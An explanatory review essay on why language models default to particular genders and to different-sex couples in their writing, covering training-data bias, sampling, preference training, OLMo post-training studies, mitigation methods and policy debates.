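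The rules allow a model to keep the original pronouns, avoid pronouns or use "they". Adding a "he" or "she" counts as gendering, and changing a gendered word to a different gender counts as misgendering. The rules allow "they" even for someone who has asked for "she" or "he", although this can misgender them.

In the published trial, in April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text in the dataset as journalism and, separately, made it funnier. The trial did not include summaries, which the dataset could also test. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. They did much worse when the original used "they" or no pronoun, often adding a gender that followed stereotypes. For example, a social worker became "her" and a "nice lady". For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

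The models were least reliable with singular "they", the pronoun that many nonbinary people use. One text used "they" for a Mrs Thompson throughout. GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but left "they" inside a quotation. A human editor might have done the same because of the title "Mrs", and nothing in the text shows whether Mrs Thompson is nonbinary. In another text, the writer had met Mr Jackson next door and said "They seem fine". Gemini wrote about a family, "the Jacksons", instead of one neighbour.

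The models also sometimes removed a person's gender. Gemini changed a male florist and a male hairdresser from "he" to "they", but the trial found no such change for anyone whose gender fitted the stereotype. This is acceptable under the rules, but it removes only the details that would surprise a reader.

Some of the other errors came from assumptions about couples. Eli Thompson apparently became a woman because the text mentioned "the husband". When a writer looked forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", Gemini's version assumed the writer was a man and had Kelsey making "an honest man out of me". But GPT-4o handled a similar announcement about a woman named Joselyn well by writing "their engagement", and Gemini left a customer's gender open when the gift was for "their husband".

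A small extension of *ProText* could show how often a model infers a person's gender from their partner's. A researcher could replace "the husband" in Eli's text with "the wife" or "the roommate", have a model rewrite each version several hundred times, and count how often it calls Eli "her". If this happened mainly with "the husband", the model would be assuming that Eli's marriage is heterosexual, whereas equal rates across all three versions would mean it was misreading the name.

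## Why do models have these defaults?

When a model turns Eli Thompson into a woman because a text mentions "the husband", it is probably following a pattern in its training text, where most husbands have wives. But training text can't explain everything. For most jobs, some models make the worker a woman more often than their training text does, and many models write about same-sex couples far less often than such couples occur in real life. Sampling and post-training can both change how often a pattern appears.

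Researchers can follow these steps in the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data and the versions saved between stages. Outsiders can't do this for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so explanations of those models' defaults are mostly inferences from their output.

### Who appears in the training text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues examined Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo 7B model. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Overall, the female share was lower than women's share of the US workforce.

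Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume, which researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, web pages may rarely mention that grass is green. Unusual events, by contrast, get too much attention. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

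*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) points out that reporting bias overlaps with markedness. Writers are more likely to label same-sex couples than other couples, but some hide that a couple is same-sex. *Using Sociolinguistic Variables to Reveal Changing Attitudes Towards Sexuality and Gender* (2021) explains that people may choose a neutral word such as "partner" because revealing a non-heterosexual orientation can bring social disadvantages and personal risks. LGBT+ people readily use gendered words where they feel accepted.

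An invented example shows how far writers' choices about what to mention can distort the numbers in a corpus. Suppose a corpus describes 1,000 couples, 50 of them same-sex. Writers reveal both partners' genders for all 950 different-sex couples but only 30 of the same-sex ones. They name the orientation of 10 different-sex couples and 20 same-sex ones.

Same-sex couples then make up 5% of all couples, 3% of those whose genders are visible (30 of 980) and 67% of those whose orientation is named (20 of 30). A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would write few same-sex love stories but make many characters gay when filling in a form that includes orientation, as some models do.

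*Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) found weak evidence of markedness in two collections of fiction. The study hid words such as "woman" and "man" and looked at what a model predicted in their place. Words such as "gay" and "lesbian" were among the candidates at 21 of the 4,972 places where the text had "woman" or "women", but they didn't show the same pattern for "man". This fits the idea that "man" is the unspoken human standard, though 0.4% of places is very little evidence.

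Larger models may partly overcome reporting bias. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate the bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones seemed to avoid some forms of it. This result may not carry over to fiction, because a love story has no right answer in the way a colour question does. A model that can accurately state how common same-sex couples are may still never write about one.

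Models also don't simply copy the frequencies in their training text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, one to fill in missing words and the other to predict the next word. The models trained to fill in missing words used gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Among the next-word models, larger ones used male pronouns less often. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) likewise found that speech translation models didn't closely follow how often each term was masculine or feminine in their training data.

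### How sampling exaggerates a majority

Suppose 95% of the couples in the relevant text are different-sex, and a model has learned exactly that share. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares them:

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.9025 / 0.905 ≈ 99.7%

Same-sex couples fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 360. If the software always takes the likeliest answer, they disappear.

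This calculation treats the kind of couple as a single token, but in a real story several names and pronouns determine it. For example, the partner's name might decide whether a female character is in a same-sex couple. If 19 men's names and one woman's name each have a probability of 5%, squaring the probabilities changes nothing, because all 20 names remain equally likely. But if one man's name has a probability of 60%, and seven other men's names and the woman's name have 5% each, squaring reduces the woman's name to 0.7%. The effect depends on how strongly the model favours particular names.

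Some models favour them very strongly. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that Claude keeps pairing characters called Elena and Marcus, whereas GPT's favourite, Elara Voss, has no fixed partner. The pair needn't be lovers, but a model that reuses it in a love story has settled both genders at once. (Marcus was also the usual love interest in the nurse stories.)

Sampling can't be the main cause of the defaults, though. Even at temperature 1.0, Claude included no same-sex couples when writing about the nurse. Finkley and colleagues found that temperature had no major effect on the gender of the animals in their study. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. Most of the skew must already be in the models' probabilities before sampling.

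### How ratings favour typical answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. In the preference training that follows, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to produce more of the preferred kind. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

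These stages can leave a model with far less variety than its training text, a problem known as mode collapse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small current models, using requests as simple as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and about half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

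One of the four models was an OLMo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. The words were rare in the pretraining text. In post-training, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them, but the share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the final reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters and towards harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. They didn't test that idea or count the characters' genders. Still, a small part of the training data may be enough to set a default, and this could also be true of how models write about couples.

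The mathematics of preference training suggests how variety gets lost. Training rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. It looks for the model π that maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward and π_ref is the earlier model. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution is:

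π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to maximise equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*). KL is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. This means training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add the assumption that raters like typical text for its own sake. The reward is then an answer's true quality plus a bonus for being likely under the earlier model:

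r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Putting this into the solution turns the bonus into exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already there gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). The table applies it to the 95% example, again treating the kind of couple as a single choice:

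| α/β | Power | Equivalent temperature | Different-sex couples | Same-sex couples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 98.8% | 1 in 84 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 99.7% | 1 in 362 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 99.99% | 1 in 6,860 |

If raters slightly prefer the familiar version of a story, training on their ratings could nearly eliminate same-sex couples from a model's stories, even if the raters don't dislike such couples. Unlike the effect of a low temperature setting, this change is built into the model, so sampling at a temperature of 1.0 doesn't undo it.

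To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset called HelpSteer. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same score for correctness and had also rated each answer's overall helpfulness. Answers that were more probable under a base model (one without post-training) tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

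The result supports the theory, but we can't use 0.57 to predict the share of same-sex couples. Zhang and colleagues estimated that number from the likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and if typical text is often clearer, some of the apparent bias is good judgement. The theory also describes an optimum that real training may not reach.

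Other research also points to preference training more than to SFT. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to that of its target data, whether the model starts out with too little variety or too much.

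### What changes after pretraining

Thaler and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo 7B and found that post-training did not simply amplify the existing gender skew, which would have made jobs that lean male in the training text almost entirely male. The numbers below show the average distance from an even gender split in percentage points, so a job with 75% men or 75% women scores 25.

| Sector | Training text | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
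| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and extraction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Administrative support | 10 | 12 | 24 | 31 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| All occupations | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |

The base model followed the training text and exaggerated its skew towards men. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), women's share rose in most occupations, and the final model over-represented them in most. That model was as far from an even split as the training text, but often in the other direction. Women's share changed less in jobs traditionally associated with men than in others.

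Some of the base model's exaggeration may come from the counting method. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in the corpus, but they counted a model's answer only if all its gendered words had the same gender, which can make a moderate skew look larger. They also gave the base model unfinished sentences but asked the other two models questions, so the difference between the base model and the other two isn't purely a result of training.

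Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the comparison with the newer OLMo 3 7B. They collected 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The stories came from the base model and from the versions after SFT, after DPO, and after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage.

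If the base model made half the workers in some job women, these figures would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. A job that started at 2% would only reach 6%. The same push can therefore create a surplus of women in many jobs and still leave nearly every carpenter a man, without anyone treating carpenters differently. (The statistical model assumes an equal push for every job, so it can't confirm that this happened.)

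The evidence is stronger for the first increase than for the later ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.72–3.11, 1.65–4.65 and 2.14–4.62, so all three versions clearly differ from the base model, but not clearly from each other. As in the older study, the base model also needed a different kind of prompt.

Some of the surplus of women arises before post-training. The OLMo 3 base model already wrote a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. The older OLMo base model did the opposite. Newer web text contains more writing by chatbots, which might have passed their habits on to OLMo 3. This is a guess, though, and Hamilton and Mimno describe the model's pretraining documents as predominantly human-written.

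Gadhia and colleagues then looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples used for SFT. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the selected occupations were mainly associated with men. They conclude that neither figure explains the increase. But a count across the whole dataset could miss a small set of influential examples. If a few thousand stories can make a model write about lighthouses again and again, a few thousand stories about female engineers might have a similar effect. Most of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data come from logs of people using ChatGPT, so the model could also have picked up ChatGPT's defaults.

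The effect of DPO may depend more on how preferred and rejected answers differ than on the overall gender balance of the data. Thaler and colleagues found that both kinds of answer leaned male in the older model's preference data, but the rejected ones leaned further (an average imbalance of 20.4%, compared with 12.8% for the preferred ones). Training on those pairs could make women more common in the model's writing even though the preferred answers contained more men than women. This can't explain the increase after SFT, which came before DPO.

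Post-training can also make a bias worse. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, tested 16 versions of older Llama and Pythia models with openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for trans, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for women and men:

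| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly reduced the gap in both Pythia models, hardly changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. SFT followed by DPO, the usual order, increased it in three of the four models. In one example, the base Llama 13B continued a sentence about an "out and proud bigender person" with a remark that transitioning is slow but important. After DPO, its continuation described the person as "living a lie" and afraid of losing their job. A negative score can reflect sympathy for someone's hardship, but the stories had become bleaker.

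Ovalle and colleagues also used the formula for π* to estimate what the training had rewarded, since an answer that became more likely must have had a higher reward. They took hostile sentences from the WinoQueer benchmark and compared versions about gender-diverse people with versions about women or men. Seven of the eight DPO models favoured the version about gender-diverse people more than half the time, and Llama 13B did so in 92% of pairs after SFT and DPO. But the prompt asked which statement was "more likely", so a model might choose a statement because it recognises the stereotype.

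The training data may be partly responsible. These models learned from three preference datasets, one of which contains Reddit arguments about trans athletes. Another includes insults so that a model can learn to refuse them. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses only the preferred answers, may teach the model to repeat harmful material rather than reject it. They didn't test this by retraining without the material.

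### Did developers correct the defaults on purpose?

Developers may have tried to make models less stereotyped and overcorrected. This could explain the surplus of women in many jobs, but no developer's account has settled the question. There is indirect evidence that developers were at least checking for this kind of bias. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed public documents for 15 leading model families in 2024. The documents for Gemini, for example, listed three tests that cover gender stereotypes, including two about occupations. The reviewed tests rarely covered nonbinary people. A developer who trained a model to do well on these tests would have a reason to change the genders it gives nurses and engineers, but not the genders it gives couples.

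The surplus could also come from raters' tastes rather than a policy. In the usual model of preferences, a reward difference of 0.3 means that raters choose one answer over the other 57% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value used for Ovalle and colleagues' models, the formula for π* multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e³, or about 20. If a model made 95% of its engineers men, a 57% to 43% preference for stories about women could bring it close to an even split. Real training might change the model less, but raters wouldn't need strong views to change a default, and a developer might not notice their preference.

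The neutral animals are harder to interpret. Finkley and colleagues suspected that developers had overlooked animals, but they concluded from the large differences between models that post-training probably plays a role. They acknowledged that pretraining data or the design of the models could be responsible. Some couples in Gillespie's stories were of unclear gender, and Gillespie thought such avoidance was almost certainly deliberate, but this too was inferred from finished models. A simpler explanation for the animals is that English speakers ordinarily call a bear "it".

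OLMo 3 could provide much better evidence. Its Instruct version wrote the highest share of gender-neutral animals, and its earlier versions are public. Anyone could prompt each version with the line about the river and see when "it" becomes the most common pronoun. If the base model already used "it" for most bears, post-training couldn't be the main reason. Having the same versions write love stories would show whether same-sex couples disappear during preference training, as the sharpening theory predicts. None of the three comparisons of base and post-trained models counted couples.

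### Where the assistant's character comes from

A model's own apparent gender needs a further explanation, because the "I" in its training text belongs to millions of different people. One account, often called the persona selection model, is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, and post-training selects one of them. The example answers used in post-training show someone polite, patient and well informed. The model then fills in other traits, including gender, from what its training text associates with such a character. Since the release of ChatGPT, that text has included a great deal of writing by and about chatbots.

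Models' mistakes about their own names support this account. When there is no system prompt and a user asks which model they are talking to, DeepSeek V3 sometimes answers that it is ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 sometimes answers that it is Claude. Most models rarely get their name wrong, and the mistakes can depend on the language. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has given a wrong name in Chinese but not in English. This makes sense if a model relies on clues about which assistant usually writes a given kind of text.

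But a company might also train its model on another model's answers, and the model could learn the other's name from them. That would explain why Kimi, when it gets its own name wrong, nearly always calls itself Claude. It's a less natural explanation for a Claude model that calls itself Qwen in Chinese. Experiments with narrow training support the persona account more clearly. Models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training contained only bird names, so the models must have generalised from them to a kind of writer.

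If gender works the same way, a model should tend to adopt the gender that its training text gives to assistants. But the clues in that text conflict, since Siri and Alexa had female voices while the confident, technical style of many chatbots fits a masculine stereotype. Grammar can also affect which gender a model uses. In one Russian answer, a Claude model that mistakenly identified itself as DeepSeek-V3 used the feminine form of "created", to agree with the noun "model", and then the masculine form of "ready" when offering help. The account could explain either form after the fact, so examples like this don't test it.

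Nobody seems to have properly tested whether models take their gender from training text about AI assistants. A researcher could train three copies of an open base model on thousands of invented news articles about assistants, using "she" for the assistants in one copy's articles, "he" in another's and "it" in the third's. After identical post-training, each copy would answer everyday questions in Polish. If each copy's gendered verb endings matched the pronouns in its articles, its gender would have come from those articles.

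## Can the defaults be changed, and what should replace them?

The easiest way to change a default is to ask for something else, which worked every time Gillespie requested two men in love. Users can do this without access to the model's training, but it only helps those who think of it, and naming an identity tends to produce stock plots. Subtler hints, such as the words "his partner" in Rios-Sialer's nurse stories, are unreliable.

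Someone who wants variety without choosing the details can ask the model for it. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after one such prompt, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. Users can also ask for balance.

### Asking for balance

In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) had three models write very short stories about professionals in 25 occupational groups, with 24 stories in each answer. In the plain prompt, they asked only that every character have a gender and an ethnicity. In a second prompt, they asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both.

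For the third method, the researchers counted the characters in a plain batch, showed the model the counts and asked it to explain them. They then put the explanation into a new prompt that also asked for balance.

Gender was already close to even under the plain prompt, with 51.5% women for each model. The share of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men left more room for improvement:

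| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Request plus the model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanations helped Claude, but Llama did better with the simple request. GPT-4 Turbo moved further from balance overall. Its share of women rose to 52.9% with the simple request and 53.8% with the explanations, and with the explanations no occupational group had more men than women.

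The method improved the balance of ethnicities more than that of genders, which were more balanced to begin with. In Claude's stories, combinations of gender and ethnicity had ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times their equal share, and this narrowed to between 0.7 and 1.3. It's unclear how much of that improvement came from the explanations, because the final prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the simpler request didn't. Testing a prompt with the new wording and no explanation would show which part mattered.

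Dimgba and colleagues read 1,200 of the stories and gave them top marks for coherence, so balance did not obviously reduce quality. The new method did change how characters were described. Claude's Asian and Pacific Islander characters had often "explained" things and been "patient", but now they "optimized" and "led".

A more serious limitation is that the models wrote 24 stories at once. A model can balance a batch by keeping count, but not when someone asks for a single story. Writing in batches also cut each story to one to three sentences. The study counted only women and men and didn't look at couples, so it doesn't show whether a request for balance would produce more same-sex love stories.

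### Training on inclusive Polish

Developers can also change a model by training it further. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) did this for Polish in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*. Writers of Polish often use masculine nouns for women and mixed groups. One of the paper's examples calls Ursula von der Leyen a "polityk", the masculine word for politician. They consider fully neutral Polish largely unnatural, so they wanted models to name women and men explicitly.

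Language experts rewrote standard texts by hand, which produced 23,532 training examples for proofreading and 1,728 for translation. The table shows how well Bielik-11B, the most successful model, made the same edits as the experts:

| Version of the model | Share of its edits that were correct | Share of the needed edits it made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Original, with examples in the prompt | 1.1% | 4.6% |
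| Original, with detailed guidelines in English | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| Trained | 63.9% | 56.3% |
| Trained, with detailed guidelines in Polish | 29.2% | 50.3% |

Training worked far better than instructions, and combining the two made the model worse. Part of the gain came from the model learning not to change text that needed no edits. On BLEU, which measures overlap from 0 to 100, the original model's output scored 39 against the experts' versions, and the trained model's scored 95. But the trained model still missed almost half of the edits it should have made.

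Training improved Bielik's translations from Polish into English but lowered its best BLEU score for translating English into inclusive Polish from 43 to 35. Wróblewska and Żuk suspect that the model saw too few translation examples, so it learned narrow patterns and lost some of its earlier skill. They didn't test whether the trained models still wrote fluent, coherent Polish or preserved the meaning of a text.

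Every task also began with a text someone else wrote, so the results don't show which verb endings the trained model would use for itself or whether it would invent different characters.

### Instructions against misgendering

Some systems check a finished answer and have the model try again. Dimgba and colleagues describe one called AXOLOTL, which compares an answer with known biased associations and steers the model towards neutral or pleasant alternatives. This could catch a demeaning phrase, but not a default that is noticeable only across many stories.

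Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, instead put rules against misgendering in the prompt. They based their first draft of the rules on Microsoft's style guides for 42 languages and dialects, and revised it after surveying ten native speakers of each. GPT-4o then summarised 20 invented meetings per language, with and without the rules. Native speakers judged the summaries in 27 of the languages.

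The share of summaries that assumed a gender without evidence fell from 70% to 24%, and the share that misgendered someone fell from 26% to 14%. The average quality rating rose slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2. Assumptions became less common in 96% of the languages, but misgendering did so in only 54%. It became slightly more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian.

GPT-4o also judged the summaries, and its ratings improved in all four of those languages. But it agreed with the human judges about wrong genders only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). A company that relied on automatic checks could have introduced the rules in Spanish without noticing that they made things worse.

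This is strong evidence that instructions can reduce unsupported guesses about people in a text. But it comes from one model, one task and a small set of artificial meetings, and Sitaram and colleagues recommend testing the rules in each new application. The rules also don't cover which gender a model should give a character it invents.

Even native speakers disagreed about what the rules should be. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the style guide was 4.8 for Welsh but 3.4 for Hebrew. A Croatian speaker said that making the language inclusive was "like trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". German speakers disagreed about putting an asterisk inside a noun to include all genders. Under the revised rule, the model should do this sparingly, and only if the user has done it first.

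### When people choose the next word

People may still write biased text with a less biased model if they reject its suggestions. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested this with 414 people who each completed seven short stories on a phone. For 340 of them, the keyboard offered up to three possible next words at a time. The other 74 typed without suggestions.

Participants wrote stories with suggestions from a Llama 2 model. One story began "Sherry was happy to be marrying" or "Joe was happy to be marrying", and the model had hidden instructions to make the partner either a man or a woman. In other stories, it steered the gender of a doctor, a new president or a detective's partner. The direction varied at random from story to story, so participants were less likely to guess what the study was about. They could ignore the suggestions, but had to write at least 100 characters.

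A larger Llama model labelled the characters' genders, and its labels agreed well with those of ten graduate students. But it took the unfinished sentence "Sherry was happy to be marrying her" to mean that Sherry was marrying a woman, when "her" was always possessive, as in "her fiancee". The researchers removed these cases.

The table shows how many characters had the stereotypical gender for each one who didn't. For the weddings, it compares different-gender couples with same-gender ones.

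| Story | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe's wedding | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's wedding | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

People writing without help mostly wrote about straight weddings. Suggestions that fitted the stereotype made no significant difference, but suggestions that went against it had a clear effect in most of the stories. Even when every suggestion pointed towards a same-gender couple, different-gender couples remained more common.

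Writers treated the two weddings differently. Among suggestions that would have settled the partner's gender, they rejected husbands for Joe considerably more often than wives for Sherry (by 0.60 standard deviations) and more often than wives for Joe (by 0.24). Suggesting a wife for Sherry led to a statistically significant increase in couples with two women, but the increase in couples with two men wasn't statistically significant.

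The same resistance appeared in the stories about work. Writers were less likely to accept a word that made the character a woman than one that made the character a man. The gap was 0.48 standard deviations for the detective's partner, 0.44 for the president and 0.18 for the doctor. Writers also resisted some suggestions unrelated to gender. When the keyboard suggested a threatening president, only 8 of 162 stories had one.

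Given these results, evenly balanced suggestions would still produce mostly straight stories. Suppose the keyboard suggests a wife in half of the stories about Joe and a husband in the other half. At the ratios in the table, about 8% of the couples in the first half and 25% in the second would be two men, or about 17% overall. For Sherry, the corresponding figures for two women are 11% and 41%, or 26% overall. This calculation covers only stories that state the partner's gender and assumes that each half has equally many of them. A real keyboard might offer "he" and "she" side by side, and Baumler and Daumé suspect that counter-stereotypical suggestions would then have even less effect.

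A developer who wants the share of women in stories to match the real share faces a similar problem. Women made up 26.3% of US detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested women at that rate, 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, it would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time.

Whether a mostly straight result is a failure depends on the standard. Shares of 17% and 26% are well below half but far above the share of same-sex couples in the population. Even in the stories people wrote without suggestions, about 1 in 13 of Joe's weddings and 1 in 7 of Sherry's were same-gender, whereas Claude wrote no same-gender couples in 201 love stories about a nurse. The tasks were different and the human samples were small (about 29 stories for Joe and 44 for Sherry), but this hints that models can be more heteronormative than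 the people who use them.

The experiment's results apply more to keyboard suggestions than to chatbots. Earlier research suggests that longer suggestions influence writers more than single words do, and a chatbot usually writes the whole story. The instructions also warned participants that accepting suggestions too quickly could affect their pay, which may have made them reject more suggestions of every kind. Participants with only elementary English overrode the suggestions least often, so a biased keyboard might influence them the most.

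### What should a model write instead?

Researchers disagree about what these methods should aim for. One option is for models to leave gender and orientation out whenever the prompt does. This works well for texts about real people. If an email mentions someone's partner without saying more, "their partner" avoids a guess that could be wrong. Neutral wording can still misgender someone who has asked for "she" or "he", so Sitaram and colleagues' German rules require the model to use a real person's preferred pronouns.

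Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can erase women in fiction, because the animals in the stories they studied were nearly all either neutral or male. Whether or not neutral characters are replacing female ones, a developer who counted every neutral animal as a success could easily overlook the lack of female animals. Finkley and colleagues want audits to count neutral characters without treating neutrality as the goal, and they want training that spreads genders more evenly across characters.

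Dimgba and colleagues prefer equal shares because these make every group visible and don't carry past discrimination into new stories. Equal shares are also easy to check, but they work poorly for couples, and the required share changes with the number of categories. Dimgba and colleagues could aim for 50% women only because they left out nonbinary people, a limitation they acknowledge.

Matching real-world shares avoids such results and answers the complaint that correcting a model distorts reality. This matters most when readers will take the text as information. If someone asks for typical profiles of US engineers and 78% of the profiles are of women, as in Gemini's case, the result is misleading. Fiction doesn't need to match the census. But real-world shares reflect whatever barriers kept people out of a job, and matching them leaves small groups almost invisible.

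Another approach is to aim for variety without fixing exact shares, so that repeated requests for a love story produce different kinds of couples. This directly addresses the sameness of the nurse stories. Critics of deliberate correction can point to a Google image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures in 2024. Varying the partners of invented nurses wouldn't repeat that error, because there are no facts about them to get wrong. But aiming for variety leaves open whether 3% or 20% of the couples should be same-sex, and it wouldn't stop a model from describing its female engineers as nurturing.

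A model could also follow the user's context. If a woman mentions her wife and then asks for an anniversary poem, the poem should be about two women, regardless of population figures. This respects what the user wants and requires no quota. But most prompts for a love story contain no such clue, and guessing from the user's name would create the kind of difference that OpenAI's fairness test measures. Users' habits would also keep many of the old defaults in place, as the keyboard experiment shows.

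The aims conflict less if they apply to different kinds of text. Real-world proportions suit a description of the workforce, and neutral wording suits a summary of an email that doesn't reveal someone's gender. Stated context should take priority in both. For invented characters, variety seems the best aim, because it doesn't require a false statement about anyone. Even with better measurements, people would still have to decide how much variety they want.

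### What queer artists wanted

In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), 13 queer artists in the United States used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks and discussed them in workshops. Many of their complaints were about tone and restrictions rather than how often queer people appeared.

An evaluation that only counted same-sex couples would miss the problems two artists found when they asked language models for poems. One asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and compared it to "the most closeted poet I've ever read". It refused to make the poems more explicit. The other asked for a queer love poem and got lines about "hidden love". She asked for the same poem without shame, and when that version still sounded ashamed to her, she asked for one without moral judgment.

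More representation wasn't always welcome either. One participant tried to make images critical of the police and found that most of the officers in them were women of colour. She thought diversity was being used to make policing look legitimate.

Some of the artists liked GPT-4 for cover letters and work emails, while others mainly wanted to see how they could break the models. Taylor and colleagues suggest letting users opt in to looser content restrictions and having models ask a clarifying question before they generate images of people. They also say that some communities may not want such models at all. Thirteen self-selected artists can't represent queer users in general, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

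A clarifying question could work for stories too, but asking about every character would be tiresome. Offering two or three different openings and letting the user pick might make more sense. The study did not test either idea.

### Government policy

The US government took a position on deliberate correction on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's output. It defines the term to include manipulating how models represent race or sex.

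The order requires these models to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

These rules don't say how many characters in a story should be women or gay. The order doesn't require companies to keep a default, but the word "intentionally" could discourage them from correcting one. A developer who trained a model to write more same-sex couples might have to defend that decision, but would have made no such decision if the model wrote none because of its training text and raters' tastes.

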